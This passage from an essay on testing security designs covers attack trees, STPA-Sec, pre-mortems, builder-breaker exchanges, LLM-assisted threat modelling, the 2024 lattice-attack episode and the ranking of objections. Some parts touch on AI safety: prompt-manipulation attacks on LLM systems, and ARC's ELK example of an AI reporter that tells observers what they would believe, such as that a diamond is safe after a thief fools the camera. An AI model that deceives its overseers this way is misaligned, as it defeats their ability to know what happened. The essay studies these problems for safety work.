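Attack trees usually fail because a branch is missing. If nobody had thought of the build server, the cheapest attack would have appeared to cost $50,000. Adding up costs can also mislead when steps are not independent. One forged message from a manager might deceive both key-holders, which would cut the cost of the $50,000 route by about half. Since most of the numbers are guesses, the tree is more useful for comparing routes than for predicting what an attacker will spend.

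Attack trees are better than part-by-part lists at showing how small weaknesses combine. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) analyses systems that contain a large language model, using attack-defense trees, which also include the defender's measures. It treats the model as one component and traces attacks that combine ordinary intrusions, such as credential theft, with attacks on the model itself, such as manipulated prompts. It recommends doing this analysis early in development, when the owner can still choose between defences.

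STPA-Sec also works backwards, but it begins with the owner's losses and does not assume any particular attack. William Young and Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it from a method of safety analysis called STPA. Reviewers first name the losses and the states of the system that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part, and what information comes back. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous:

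- to leave the command out,
- to give it at all,
- to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order,
- to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Finally they work out how an attacker or an accident could bring about each dangerous case.

Omitting the command to install an update is dangerous if the update fixes a serious flaw. An attacker who controls the network can block the update and then exploit the flaw, even if every signature check works. A reviewer who attacked only the company's main claim could miss this, because that claim covers only what a controller installs, but a water utility would still lose its pumps. The diagram would also show that the controllers send no information back. If they reported which version they were running, the company could notice that some had stopped receiving updates.

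STPA-Sec is weakest in its diagram of commands, because people tend to draw the official arrangement and miss informal commands. For example, if a sales manager sometimes phones the key-holders to hurry them, that call is a command and belongs in the diagram. Reviewers who leave it out will not ask what happens when somebody imitates the manager's voice.

### Assuming that the design has failed

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that the failure has already happened. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method for project teams. The leader describes the plan and announces that it has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. The group then hears one reason from each person in turn until the lists run out, and afterwards the team revises the plan. The pump company's leader might say that it is three years from now and an attacker has just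 stopped four hundred pumps.

The exercise takes about an hour and needs no special training. It also makes disagreement less awkward. An engineer who doubts that busy key-holders read what they sign may not want to say so at a meeting where everyone likes the design. When the leader has asked everyone for a reason the design might fail, the engineer can raise that doubt as part of the exercise.

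The evidence for pre-mortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein wrote in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article that imagining that an event has already occurred improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. He attributed this to a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, reported in *Back to the Future*. They called the technique prospective hindsight. To find out why it might work, they separately varied whether an event was set in the past or the future and whether its outcome was certain.

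Changing the time made little difference. Certainty mattered more. People explaining a sure event gave longer explanations, and a higher share of their reasons referred to specific happenings. A second experiment suggested that certainty changes the type of explanation people choose, not how long they spend on it. The experiments didn't test whether the reasons correctly predicted anything, so the 30% figure doesn't measure how many more flaws a pre-mortem will find. The results suggest that the leader should state the failure as a fact, since asking what might go wrong leaves the outcome uncertain.

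Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the full pre-mortem technique in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). Participants evaluated a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, and a pre-mortem lowered their confidence in it more than ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. This is useful if people were too confident to begin with, but it could lead them to give up a good design if the plan was sound.

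Pre-mortems often produce vivid stories that nobody can check. "The key-holders got careless" is a plausible start, but it leaves out who took advantage and how. The team can fix this by rewriting each story in the form described earlier, with an attacker, conditions, actions and consequences. Participants also tend to recall failures they already know about, so a pre-mortem is a poor way to find flaws that only a specialist would spot, such as an error in the signature method.

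### Builders and breakers

In a builder-breaker exchange, the design changes after each objection, whereas the methods described so far produce a list of objections to a fixed design. A builder proposes a strategy, and a breaker describes a concrete case in which it fails. The builder must then repair or replace the strategy so that it handles this case and all the earlier ones.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems trustworthy, uses this exchange in theoretical work. Its best-known example is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu on how to get an AI system to say honestly what it knows. The report describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for people to follow. People judge its work through a camera. If a thief put a screen showing the diamond in front of the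 camera, the AI might know, but the people watching would not.

In the first round, the builder proposes adding a reporter, a part of the AI that answers questions about what is happening. People train it on easy cases, where they know the right answers, and hope it stays honest in hard ones. The breaker replies that training could instead produce a reporter that predicts what a human observer would believe. In the easy cases, the human belief is correct, so both reporters give the same answers and training cannot distinguish between them. When a thief fools the camera, the second reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

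In the second round, the builder changes the training data. One person operates the vault and tries to fool another, who watches through the camera. The operator knows what really happened and supplies the correct answers. A reporter that imitates the observer would now make mistakes in training, which deals with the first counterexample. But the breaker describes a reporter that predicts what someone with the operator's knowledge would believe. This reporter answers perfectly in training but fails when the AI uses or notices a trick that the operator does not understand.

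The repair only reduces the problem, because the operator knows more than the observer but less than the AI. Several later proposals in the report fail in more surprising ways. One penalises complicated reporters, in the hope that imitating a person is more complicated than reporting the truth. The breaker describes an AI whose model of the world is so complex that the truthful reporter is the more complicated one, so the penalty favours the one that imitates a person.

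ARC opened the exchange to outsiders in early 2022. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a training strategy qualified for $5,000 without solving the whole problem if it handled all the existing counterexamples, so that a breaker would need a new one. A strategy that ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. If ARC published a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to handle it too. None of the 197 proposals won the top prize, but ARC awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

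The rule rewarded progress that a pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden. But ARC also paid for new counterexamples and for ideas that clarified the problem, so the number of prizes is not the number of strategies that survived the known cases. ARC admitted that the rules were not fully precise.

ARC asks the breaker for the worst case, while acknowledging that such cases may not occur in practice. This is sensible for research on systems that do not exist yet, because nobody can estimate how often they would fail. In ordinary engineering, a breaker can nearly always think of another failure, so the exchange can go on endlessly unless the threat model limits which cases count. A builder may also patch each case separately and end up with a complicated design that handles only the cases the breaker raised.

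The pump company could apply the exchange to the old-update attack. The builder has each controller refuse any update with a lower version number than the installed software. The breaker objects that if a faulty release stops the pumps, the company cannot return to the previous version. The builder then has the key-holders sign the previous software again under a higher version number. The exchange might take ten minutes, and an ordinary list of threats would probably have included only its first step.

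### Language models as reviewers

A language model can take part in any of these methods, and it works far faster than a person. Researchers have mainly tested whether models can find defeaters in assurance cases and threats in system diagrams. Many of the models they used are now several generations old, so current models would probably find more than the rates below indicate, but the difficulties of judging the results are more likely to remain.

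In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, could find defeaters that people had already identified in assurance cases. It fully identified more than half, partially identified others, and missed fewer than 15%. The ones it missed challenged unstated assumptions, which is a serious gap because designers also find these hardest to see. The model also proposed five new defeaters that the researchers considered feasible, along with some far-fetched ones.

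*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports on 171 defeaters that a model generated for two industrial assurance cases. Only about 5% were beyond repair (for example, incoherent or irrelevant). About 52% gave concrete information on what was wrong, where in the argument and why. Eight practitioners then used the tool while developing assurance cases and adopted about 32% of its defeaters. People found some defeaters that the model missed (about 23%), and the model found some that people missed (about 30%), which is a good reason to use both.

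Viger argues that a model's mistakes do little harm here, because an invented defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. This is true of a single defeater, but somebody has to read the two-thirds that the practitioners did not adopt, and a long list of weak objections can make a good one easy to miss. The problem becomes much worse when strangers send in machine-written reports in bulk. The practitioners were also judging objections to their own arguments, so some of the defeaters they rejected may have been valid.

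Experts find it hard to agree on which machine-written objections are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, compared the marks that two reviewers had given to the same set of defeaters. These came from assurance cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. The reviewers gave 0, 1 or 2 for how well each defeater explained the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

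κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The results ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The lowest was for the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, where the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75, or 56%. They would have agreed on about 57% by chance, because both gave most defeaters the top mark. Kappa can seem too low when marks bunch together like this, but even the highest result shows only moderate agreement. A statement such as "half the model's objections were concrete" therefore depends a good deal on who marked them.

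Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the marking, using the defeaters that both experts had agreed on. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84. Using the program should make the marks more consistent, but it cannot make them more correct than the experts' shared judgement, and defeaters that two experts agree on may well be the easy ones.

Another approach is to test the model on a system whose flaws are known. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used two deliberately vulnerable applications. They gave diagrams and descriptions of them to ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on OpenAI's GPT-5, and to Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which uses STRIDE. ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. Microsoft's tool missed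 all ten that involved an AI customer support feature. Without those ten, the scores would be 55 and 39 out of 60, so the older tool's lack of AI threats explains only part of the gap.

The comparison still favours ThreMoLIA in some ways. Its best result on the larger application merged two configurations that used additional documentation. With only the data-flow diagram, it covered 46 of that application's 63 vulnerabilities, against 35 for Microsoft's tool. Adamov and colleagues also did not count false positives, because a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching vulnerability. That is reasonable for threat modelling, but it means a tool that listed every conceivable threat would get a perfect score.

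LLM-based tools do less well when their threat models are judged against people's. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models, produced by six tools for two applications involving biometric authentication, with the work of novices and experts. The tools did especially badly on the threats that experts found. Deliberately vulnerable applications are made for teaching and practice, so their flaws are probably well-known types that are often described in a model's training data. Experts are more likely to notice what is unusual about a particular system, which a company paying for a review also needs to know.

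Other studies test whether models can put a threat in the right STRIDE category. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best accuracy on threats to 5G mobile networks was 72%. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models and found that larger models generally did better, but the improvement was neither consistent nor large enough to make them reliable. Putting a threat in the wrong category doesn't make the objection less valid, but the error matters more if the company chooses its defences by category.

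Models can also review an assurance case as a whole. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to prompt four models. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. Some of the models' reviews contained invented problems or were too generic to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that models can be effective assistants but that people still have to refine the reviews.

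Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, ask what using a model to find defeaters adds to the safety analysis that engineers already do, and at what cost. A model that finds thirty defeaters adds nothing if a proper hazard analysis would have found the same thirty. In Viger's study, the model found objections that practitioners had missed, which suggests a partial answer. A stronger test would give one group of engineers a model and another group the same number of extra hours without one.

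Using a second model to check the first is cheaper than using experts, but both models may miss the same problems. *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that generates attack trees, acknowledges this risk in its own evaluation, which a panel of models scored. The paper also did not measure how often the agents invented threats. Models also tend to favour their own output when judging, so a model that ranks objections may rank its own too high.

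Several agents asked to criticise one another may still miss flaws, because agents built on the same model may have the same blind spots and each may leave the checking to the others. A company that uses several agents to review a design should probably make one of them responsible for raising objections, much as it would appoint a critic among its staff.

The order in which people and models work may also matter. The practitioners in Viger's study found the model especially useful as a check after their own first pass. If the pump company's reviewers read the model's list first, they may spend their time on its objections and never think of their own.

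## Tests that separate substantive objections from weak ones

Suppose the search leaves the pump company with sixty objections. Some describe real ways to stop a pump, some rest on a misreading of the documents, and some are complaints that nobody could act on. Investigating all sixty thoroughly could take longer than designing the update scheme, so the company needs a quicker way to tell which ones are worth investigating.

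### What an objection can attack

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) sorts defeaters by whether they attack an argument's evidence, its claim, or the unstated rule that connects the two. It illustrates these parts with an example adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen. The evidence is Harry's birthplace, the claim is his citizenship, and the unstated rule is that people born in Bermuda are British citizens. The last column of the table applies the scheme to the claim that a controller installs a file only if two different keys have signed it. The evidence for that claim is a set of test results.

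| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Harry's citizenship | The controller's signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry has renounced his citizenship | A controller has installed a file signed twice with the same key |
| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was born in London | The test results come from an older version of the code |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Harry's parents were neither British nor settled in Bermuda | The tests never tried a file signed twice with the same key |

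The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones, and Goodenough and colleagues credit Henry Prakken with a third kind, undermining defeaters. Only a rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false. Harry could still be British if he was born in London, and the controller's code could be perfect even though the tests were incomplete. If a rebutting objection is upheld, the company may therefore have to redesign something, while an afternoon of extra testing might settle either of the other kinds.

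Designers sometimes answer an undercutting objection as if it were a rebutting one. For example, a reviewer may point out that the tests never tried a file signed twice with the same key, and an engineer may reply that no controller has ever accepted such a file. That is true, but if nobody has tried one, it is not evidence that a controller would reject it.

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) treat a claim as unsupported as soon as someone raises a defeater against it. If investigation refutes the defeater, they assess the claim as though nobody had raised it. If investigation sustains the defeater, the claim stays unsupported until the designers change the argument or the system, or knowingly accept the problem as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby call the claim false only when the defeater states the claim's exact opposite. The rule stops a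 company from relying on a claim that someone has good reason to doubt, but it also lets a careless remark suspend a sound claim until someone refutes the remark.

Counting objections doesn't separate the serious ones from the weak ones. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, expresses confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. If designers have eliminated four of six doubts, their confidence is "4 out of 6", which does not mean that the claim has a 67% chance of being true. This count gives trivial and serious doubts the same weight, so designers could improve their score by listing doubts that are easy to remove. Goodenough and colleagues are more interested in the doubts that remain than in the total. They concede that people can always think of more doubts, and they stop when no further doubt seems credible, which leaves a good deal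 to the judgement of whoever decides what is credible.

### Is it true, does it matter, and can the designers overcome it?

An objection can be true but make no difference to the design's conclusion. If the written signing procedure gives the wrong job title for one key-holder, the company should correct it, but the error doesn't make the controllers any less safe. Each objection therefore raises three separate questions: whether it is true, whether the design's conclusion depends on it, and whether the designers can overcome it.

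Designers tend to jump to the third question. When a reviewer shows that controllers will install old updates, an engineer may say that a version check would fix it. The engineer is probably right, but the objection is still true and the design is still vulnerable until somebody adds the check. Someone who later reads "we can fix that" in the meeting minutes may also think the fix was made.

People can also let the cost of a fix influence their judgment of whether an objection is true. If a fix would need a new chip in every controller, the company has a strong reason to hope the reviewer is mistaken, and may accept a poor rebuttal. It should therefore decide whether an objection is true before anyone estimates what a fix would cost.

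Asking first whether an objection matters often saves time. Finding out whether a signing library has a hidden flaw could take months, but anyone can see within minutes that such a flaw would be serious. The company can assume the objection is true, ask what would change, and stop there if nothing would.

### Restating an objection before judging it

A badly worded objection can rest on a good observation. A reviewer who writes "I don't trust this business with the keys" may have noticed that the key-holders sign updates on the same laptops they use for email. A busy engineer would be tempted to reject the objection, which would mean rejecting the observation too.

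Before testing an objection, someone should rewrite it in the strongest form that the facts allow, specifying the attacker, conditions, actions and consequences. In this case, an attacker sends two key-holders an email attachment that takes over their laptops, waits until they next unlock their keys, and has each laptop sign a second file. The reviewer should confirm that this is what they meant. The rewriter should preferably not be the engineer who designed the signing process, because people tend to write the version they already know how to answer.

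Rewriting can also make an objection narrower. If the company shows that its laptops block email attachments, it has answered the rewritten version but perhaps not the reviewer's worry, since an attacker might take over the laptops another way. Keeping the original wording next to the new wording makes this easier to notice. Sometimes the person rewriting a vague complaint thinks of a different and better objection. The company should record it separately so nobody later treats an answer to one as an answer to both.

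A short conversation is usually enough. If the reviewer still can't say what would go wrong, the company can record that and move on.

### Six tests of substance

Once the objection is in its strongest form, the company can ask:

1. Does it name a load-bearing claim?
2. Does it give a path to failure that an adversary in the threat model could follow?
3. Could an observation or a calculation settle it?
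4. Is it inside the threat model, or does it show that the threat model is wrong?
5. Does it count against this design more than against the alternatives?
6. Does the design already deal with it?

All six are useful for finding weak objections, but someone who wants to dismiss a good one can misuse any of them.

To check whether the conclusion depends on a claim, the company crosses the claim out and sees whether the conclusion still follows. The company misuses this test if it insists that the reviewer choose a claim from its own list. For example, designers could say that the build-server attack contradicts nothing on their list, because the key-holders did confirm that the company had approved the release before they signed. But the list omits the assumption that the file they sign was built faithfully from that release. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss missing assumptions as a special case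 and call them "unknown knowns", a term they borrow from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek. An objection that exposes a missing assumption should pass the test, and the designers should add the assumption to the argument and look for evidence for it.

To test an objection's path to failure, the company writes out the attacker's steps and compares each with the knowledge, access and resources in the threat model. People misuse this test by demanding a working attack. A reviewer with two weeks may have to stop at "the attacker then guesses the password", although a gang with two years would not. The objection should pass if no step is clearly beyond the adversary. The test also doesn't suit objections to the evidence or the reasoning. For example, the objection that testing never covered a file signed twice with the same key describes no attack, but it is serious because the company relies on that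 testing to rule one out.

Before anyone investigates, the reviewer and the designers should each say what result would change their mind. If the reviewer says that nothing would, the company can do little with the objection. But the company shouldn't dismiss every objection that is hard to measure. Nobody can measure exactly how carefully a tired key-holder reads, but watching a few signings would give some idea. Designers can also propose an observation that doesn't settle the matter, such as that no key has gone missing in ten years. Goodenough and colleagues discuss a similar case, where logs showing no user errors are offered as evidence that the markings on a medical device's keypad are clear. The logs are weak evidence if there were too few trials, or if the users or conditions were not typical. Similarly, ten years without a missing key may only mean that nobody has tried to steal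 one.

The threat model is probably the easiest excuse to abuse, because the people defending the design often wrote it. The pump company excludes attackers with physical access to a controller. This is reasonable if the controllers sit in locked buildings, but a reviewer who photographs one in an unfenced field has shown that the exclusion is wrong. When designers reply that something is out of scope, reviewers should ask why it was excluded and whether that reason still holds. Reviewers can abuse the threat model too, by declaring it wrong whenever an attack fails within it. They should support that claim with evidence, such as an earlier incident or the price of the equipment the attack needs.

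Comparing alternatives is necessary because the company has to use some design, even if it is the one already in the field. An objection that applies equally to every option doesn't help the company choose. But designers can make almost any flaw look acceptable by comparing their proposal with a system that one stolen key can compromise. A fair comparison includes the best design the company could afford, which is often the same proposal with a small change. If all the options share a serious flaw, that may be a good reason not to send updates over the internet at all.

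Reviewers sometimes overlook an existing safeguard. The designers should then be able to point to it and explain why it works against this particular attack. A common mistake is to name a safeguard against a similar attack instead. Requiring two signatures answers a reviewer who is worried about one stolen key, but not one who has found a way to get two signatures at once. A safeguard that the company only plans to add doesn't answer the objection either.

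These tests shouldn't all carry the same weight. If nothing depends on whether the objection is right, or the design demonstrably deals with it, the company can safely stop pursuing it. A reviewer who cannot supply a full attack or a decisive experiment may just lack time, so before rejecting the objection, the company should ask what more the reviewer would need.

### Six objections to the update design

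The table gives six objections that reviewers might make to the pump updates, first in a reviewer's words and then in a stronger form.

| Objection as first worded | Strongest version |
|---|---|
| "Signatures never expire" | An attacker keeps an old signed update that has a known flaw and sends it to a controller, which installs it |
| "They all use the same library" | A flaw in the key-holders' signing library lets an attacker calculate all three private keys |
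| "People can be bought" | An attacker steals one key and bribes another key-holder to sign |
| "Quantum computers will break it" | While the controllers are still in service, someone with a quantum computer calculates the private keys from the public ones |
| "The file format is horrible" | The key-holders' software and the controller read the same file differently, so people approve one program and the controller runs another |
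| "Nothing is perfectly secure" | An attacker who does get two keys can sign updates indefinitely, because the company cannot replace the public keys in the controllers |

The objection that an attacker could replay old updates passes these tests easily. The threat model already lets the attacker store and resend files, and an engineer with one controller and two old updates could test the objection in an hour. The design as described checks only signatures, so it has no defence against replay. All four supporting claims can be true while a controller installs the old update, so the objection undercuts the argument. The designers could reply that the company did once approve that update, but no water utility would be satisfied with that answer.

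The force of the replay objection depends on the alternative. If the controllers now in the field also accept old updates, replay is no reason to keep those controllers. The objection does count against the proposal when the alternative is the same design with a version check added.

The shared library is harder to judge because nobody knows whether it has a flaw. One possible flaw is reusing random numbers. Some signature methods need a new secret random number for every signature. If the library uses the same number twice with one key, anyone who has both signatures can calculate that key. Each update includes its signature, so the attacker can collect years of them. The company can search its past signatures for repeated numbers, which would settle this version of the objection but would not rule out other flaws.

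Even without a known flaw, the objection undercuts the claim that an attacker obtains at most one key. The company's evidence is its record of how the key-holders store their keys, but even if that record is accurate, an attacker could calculate the keys without access to the storage. A designer might reply that the threat model excludes breaking the signature method, but a library can implement a mathematically sound method badly. The objection also shows a problem in the threat model, which limits the attacker to one stolen key. That limit makes sense only if obtaining a second key takes further effort, and after a flaw in a shared library it may take almost none.

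The bribery objection fails as first worded, because one bribed key-holder supplies only one of the two signatures. It is much stronger if the attacker steals one key and bribes the other key-holder. The threat model allows for one stolen key and doesn't mention bribes, while the argument assumes that a key-holder whose key is safe will sign only approved updates. The evidence for that assumption is a written procedure, which doesn't show that key-holders would refuse money. The company has to decide whether its limit of one counts only stolen keys or every key-holder whose signature the attacker can get. Bribery is still no argument for the old controllers, since one bribe is enough to compromise them.

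Suppose the company plans to use elliptic-curve signatures, a common method that a large enough quantum computer could break. The threat model excludes breaking the signature method. That is reasonable today but may not be throughout the life of a controller installed this year, so rejecting the objection as out of scope would be a mistake. Nobody can say when such a computer will exist, but the company can work out how long its controllers will stay in service and how long it would take to replace their keys. The objection counts against elliptic-curve signatures and has little to do with the two-of-three rule, since the same computer could also break a single signature made the same way.

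A reviewer who would simply have chosen another file format hasn't named a claim to dispute or described a failure, so the design doesn't need to change. A stronger objection is that two programs could read the same file differently, which is a real security problem. Engineers can test this by giving unusual files to both programs and comparing what each one reads. If they find no difference, that is evidence against the objection.

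"Nothing is perfectly secure" is true of every design, so it can't help anyone choose between designs, and no experiment could count against it. Asking what happens after an attacker gets two keys is much more useful. The design has no way to replace the public keys in the controllers, which the company can confirm in its own documents. This problem is outside the main claim, because the threat model limits the attacker to one key, but it could well change the company's decision.

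### A precise objection that turned out to be wrong

A company worried about quantum computers might replace elliptic-curve signatures with a method based on lattices, which are regular grids of points. In a grid with hundreds of dimensions, it is very hard to find the points closest to a given one. Many lattice methods rest on a related problem called learning with errors (LWE):

y = A·s + e (mod q)

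Everyone knows *y* and the table of numbers *A*. The secret is *s*, and *e* is a list of small random errors. "Mod *q*" means that the numbers wrap round at *q*, like hours on a clock. Ordinary algebra would recover the secret if there were no errors, but cryptographers knew no efficient way to recover it with the errors present, even with a quantum computer.

On April 10, 2024, Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, announced a quantum algorithm in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024). Each run of its nine steps would produce one exact equation involving the secret and the errors, and after enough runs ordinary algebra would solve for both. The algorithm would take polynomial time, meaning that the work would grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

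This was an excellent objection to lattice cryptography. Chen challenged a claim that the field depends on and set out every step for others to check. Chen also stated the algorithm's limits, writing that it did not break Kyber, an encryption scheme that US standards now call ML-KEM. With errors as small as Kyber's, the algorithm needed *q* to be at least roughly *n*², where *n* is the number of unknowns in the secret. Kyber's *q* is 3,329, while its *n* is at least 512, so *n*² is more than 262,000.

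Some readers immediately started working out the consequences for other schemes. In D P's thread *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024), on a NIST mailing list, Danilo Gligoroski noticed that *q* was larger than *n*² in Dilithium, the signature scheme that became ML-DSA, and asked whether the threat was serious. Yunlei Zhao replied that the real condition depends on the number of equations, which has to be larger than *n*, so Dilithium's *q* was still too small. Divesh Aggarwal thought this was premature. He argued that the important thing was to check whether the result was correct, because if it was, improvements would follow and break most lattice schemes.

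Aggarwal was right that a narrow escape for Dilithium would have been little comfort. But people who could not check the quantum steps could still usefully work out what was at stake. In *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, Nigel Smart admitted to being no expert on quantum algorithms and examined which real schemes met the conditions of Chen's theorem. Smart's experience suggests that deciding whether an objection matters can take days, even for an expert. On April 15 Smart concluded that the attack seemed to apply to BGV, a method of computing on encrypted data. Two days later, after studying the details, Smart concluded that it did not, because the attack would need far too many equations.

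Checking the algorithm itself was harder. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, called it a serious effort by a serious researcher and reported that none of the experts he had asked was ready to give a verdict. The proof combined lattice theory with unfamiliar quantum techniques, and few people knew both subjects well. Hans Heum set up a chat server to bring experts in the two subjects together, and 400 people joined in two days. In *Quantum algorithms for LWE* (Robson, 2024), a discussion among users of the proof-checking language Lean, Frédéric Dupuis advised against trying to check the proof by computer until the paper looked solid and only a lingering doubt remained.

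Readers meanwhile raised objections to the paper itself. Three of them show why truth, importance and the possibility of repair need separate answers.

| Objection to Chen's paper | True? | Did the result depend on it? | Could Chen overcome it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper gives the wrong list of sizes for Kyber | Yes | No | Yes, by correcting the list |
| The algorithm needs a set of numbers that doesn't exist | Yes | Yes | Yes, by changing the requirements |
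| Step 9 does not produce the equation | Yes | Yes | No |

Gligoroski pointed out the wrong list, and added that Chen's conclusion about Kyber held anyway.

The missing numbers were a more serious problem. In *A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, Shmueli observed that the algorithm needed up to about log *n* whole numbers, none larger than log *n*, with no two sharing a prime factor. Each number above 1 must have at least one prime factor of its own, and there are too few primes. If log *n* were 100, the algorithm could need about 100 such numbers, but there are only 25 primes below 100. Shmueli said that this invalidated only the current version of the paper. Chen soon posted a correction, and after corresponding with Chen, Smart described two ways around the problem, one that allowed somewhat larger numbers and one that used a fixed quantity of them.

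On April 18, eight days after the paper appeared, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found the mistake in Step 9. The calculation relied on a repeating pattern that the quantum state did not have. Step 9 was supposed to extract the equation, so without it the first eight steps gave the algorithm nothing to solve. In a note reproduced in Schneier (2024), *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, Chen thanked them both, admitted not knowing how to fix the bug, and withdrew the claim. Chen left the rest of the paper online, hoping its techniques would be useful elsewhere.

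Chen's objection was wrong, but it was specific enough for strangers to find the exact step that failed, so the doubt lasted just over a week. If Chen had written only that quantum computers would probably break lattice cryptography one day, nobody could have refuted the claim.

The refutation removed one reason for doubting lattice cryptography but did not show that it was safe. Before the bug came to light, Schneier had written that cryptographers had not analysed these systems enough to be confident in them, and that opinion did not depend on Chen's algorithm. Others tried to rescue the attack. Apon (2025), in *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing*, answered one such attempt, by Zhang, arguing that its first version worked only if the answer was known in advance and that a later version was based on a misunderstanding of quantum mechanics.

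In November 2026 Anthropic published a different attack, which succeeded at least in theory. It is a quantum algorithm, discovered by AI, for the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that the underlying problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is impractical. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards.

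The new result is true, unlike Chen's claim, which would have mattered greatly if it had been correct, but it is harder to judge how much the new result matters. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) explains in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack gains its advantage as the lattice's individual components grow. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the size of each component fixed and become stronger by adding more components. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best known attacks need. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break.

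CIRG nevertheless recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because waiting would prolong the use of older systems that a quantum computer could break with far less effort. Likewise, if the pump company rejected ML-DSA because of the new attack and kept elliptic-curve signatures, its controllers would be easier for a quantum computer to attack.

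## Ranking objections by severity and effort

Suppose twelve of the pump company's sixty objections pass the tests of substance. The company must eventually settle all of them, because under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule an open objection leaves a claim unsupported. The order still matters. If engineers spend a month improving how key-holders store their keys and then learn that the controllers need a different kind of signature, they will have wasted much of that month. If the system is already in use, a good order also shortens the time people rely on something unsafe.

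### Reasoning first, then redesign, then a score

Barrett and colleagues, who proposed the staged challenge, also propose an order for dealing with the defeaters it produces:

1. Start with objections that challenge a step in the reasoning.
2. Then take those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if investigation sustained them.
3. Give each remaining objection a score, and start with the highest.

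The first two steps are meant to avoid wasted work. If part of the reasoning fails, even good evidence supporting it may no longer matter. A broad redesign can make earlier test results useless because the system tested no longer exists.

For the pump updates, the objections about replaying old updates and the shared signing library would rank first, because both undercut the argument. The objections about the quantum computer and the public keys that nobody can replace would rank next, because either might require new hardware. The score would determine the rank of the objection that two programs read the same file differently.

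This order is sensible but too strict. The replay objection needs only an hour's test, but the library could take months. If the company finishes with the library before considering the public keys, it may have ordered its chips by then. The company should probably do the very quick checks first, whichever step they belong to, and then look for decisions with a deadline. Barrett and colleagues allow for one kind of deadline. They recommend that a team investigate an objection early if the necessary experts or equipment are available only for a limited time.

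### Calculating the score

The score uses three numbers between 0 and 1. *Probability* is the team's estimate that investigation will sustain the objection. *Impact* is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if investigation refuted it. *Effort* is the work needed to settle it, relative to the others. Each number has a weight, *w*, which the team chooses in advance:

score = (*w*₁ × probability + *w*₂ × impact) ÷ (*w*₃ × effort)

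Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with part of a safety case about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. The claim is that if criminals use an AI system for a new type of attack, the developer will notice and take the system offline within seven days. Three claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five days, and the system goes offline within one day of that revision.

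One objection is that new types of attack made without AI have gone undetected for many weeks. Another is that staff have ignored the shutdown procedure when managers were under pressure to keep the system running. To calculate each objection's impact, the team multiplies its confidence in the parts of the argument, first using its current confidence and then using the confidence it would have if it refuted that objection. The numbers in the table are hypothetical. In each product, the first figure is how strongly the evidence supports the claim and the second is confidence in the evidence's source.

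| Part of the argument | As things stand | Detection objection refuted | Shutdown objection refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 | 0.48 |
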